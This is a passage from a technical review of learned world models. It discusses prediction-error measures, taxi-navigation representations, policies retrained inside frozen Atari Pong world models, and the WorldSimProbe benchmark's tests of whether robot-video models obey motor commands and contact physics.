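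The TD-MPC2 results suggest a limit to this view. Vakalis also computed a version of the prediction error restricted to what matters for value. This restricted error ranked the five models exactly as a standard value-based measure did. However, only the unrestricted error tracked the models' returns, and it agreed only weakly with the value-based measure. This hints that value-based measures can overlook errors that matter, though the evidence comes from only five related models.

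Beckmann and colleagues propose studying separate abilities, such as representing the streets, tracking a position and heading for a goal, rather than asking whether a network "has a world model". They also defend networks' tendency to group states by their legal moves, which Vafa and colleagues treat as a sign of a shallow model. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so when the network confuses two of them, it often still produces a legal turn. The network has a detailed map as well as this grouping.

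Their approach is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because a partial model can work for one use and fail at another. For example, the shortest-path taxi model works for a driver who follows every instruction but is nearly useless after a few wrong turns. Planning makes this problem worse because a planner, by design, evaluates actions that are rare in the training data.

### Frozen world models in *Pong*

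*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests this using only outputs, not hidden states. The researchers trained five agents and froze each agent's world model. They then trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside each frozen model and had that policy play the real game. Of these agents, TWISTER and STORM predict with transformers, and Simulus uses a related design. *Pong* scores run from −21 to 21.

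| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In rollouts, the predicted games looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions. When an independent *Pong* player chose them, balls and paddles disappeared, balls reversed in mid-air, and STORM sometimes did not respond to the player's commands.

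The original agents may have succeeded because their world models only had to be accurate near the current policy's behaviour and kept learning from new games as that behaviour changed. The researchers tested this by freezing the world models partway through training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then got worse, and TWISTER was less affected. However, Simulus did not decline and STORM showed no clear pattern, so this is at most part of the explanation.

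They also trained new versions of the models with an extra penalty for drawing the ball badly. For four of the five designs, policies trained on images from these models scored 6 to 12 points higher. The policy for the fifth, STORM, still scored −21. STORM's main fault was a poor response to actions, which drawing a clearer ball would not fix. This fits the distinction between representing a state and predicting how actions change it.

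The predictions are probably better than the drops in score suggest. A policy trained in a fixed model can learn to exploit a few errors, so it may play badly even if the model is mostly accurate. The researchers also trained each agent only once. STORM's results on other Atari games look especially suspicious because it scored exactly zero in 13 of 26, including *Crazy Climber*, where random play scores about 10,780. The new policy may have learned to press one useless button. This could happen if the model ignores actions, since every button would then look equally good, or if there was a problem in the retraining.

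The three-gate audit could help separate these explanations for STORM. The concept would be the paddle's position, and the two actions would be moving up and moving down. If a probe can read the resulting difference in position from the real frames that follow but not from the predicted ones, the model's transition is at fault.

### Robots that touch nothing

*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to six world models that generate video of robot arms from motor commands. The checks require the robot to move as commanded and objects to respond only to what the robot actually does. The benchmark has more than 18,000 test cases from three physics simulators, which supply the correct result for each.

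To test the first requirement, researchers made small changes to a successful sequence of commands. In a cube-stacking task, real attempts began to fail once the change reached 0.05. Videos from the model LingBot-VA kept showing success until the change reached 0.374, and those from Cosmos-3-Nano until 1.78, about 36 times the true limit. A planner that relied on these videos would accept many plans that fail. The robot's motion in the videos also became less accurate as the commands became less typical for the scene (average rank correlation −0.43).

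For the second, they built scenes in which the robot never makes effective contact, so the object should stay where it is. The models got 75.0% of cases right when an extra object was nearby, 54.5% when the arm passed close to the object, and only 38.6% when the scene looked like contact but the commands couldn't produce it. The models seem to have learned that objects move when a robot appears to touch them, even if its commands wouldn't move them.

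This test scores only one kind of mistake. Co and colleagues didn't score missed contacts because the models rarely missed a real contact in a preliminary check, so a model that never moved any object could do well. Models have improved quickly on the error the test does measure. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports 85.7% on one of the three simulators, where the best of the original six models scored 77.5%.

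People and other AI models can miss these faults when they judge the videos. When the commands were unusual, an AI judge rated the robot as following them in 91.7% of videos, while people did so in 42.2%. Co and colleagues instead compare the motion of the robot's arm, pixel by pixel, with the simulator's version, which matched people's ratings much more closely.

They also trained robot policies on videos from three of the models. On ordinary movements, all the policies succeeded between 78% and 86% of the time. On unusual ones, they succeeded 53%, 34% and 21% of the time, ranking in the same order as the models' accuracy on unusual commands. With one task and three models, that order could be luck, but a test of only ordinary movements would have missed the gap between 53% and 21%.
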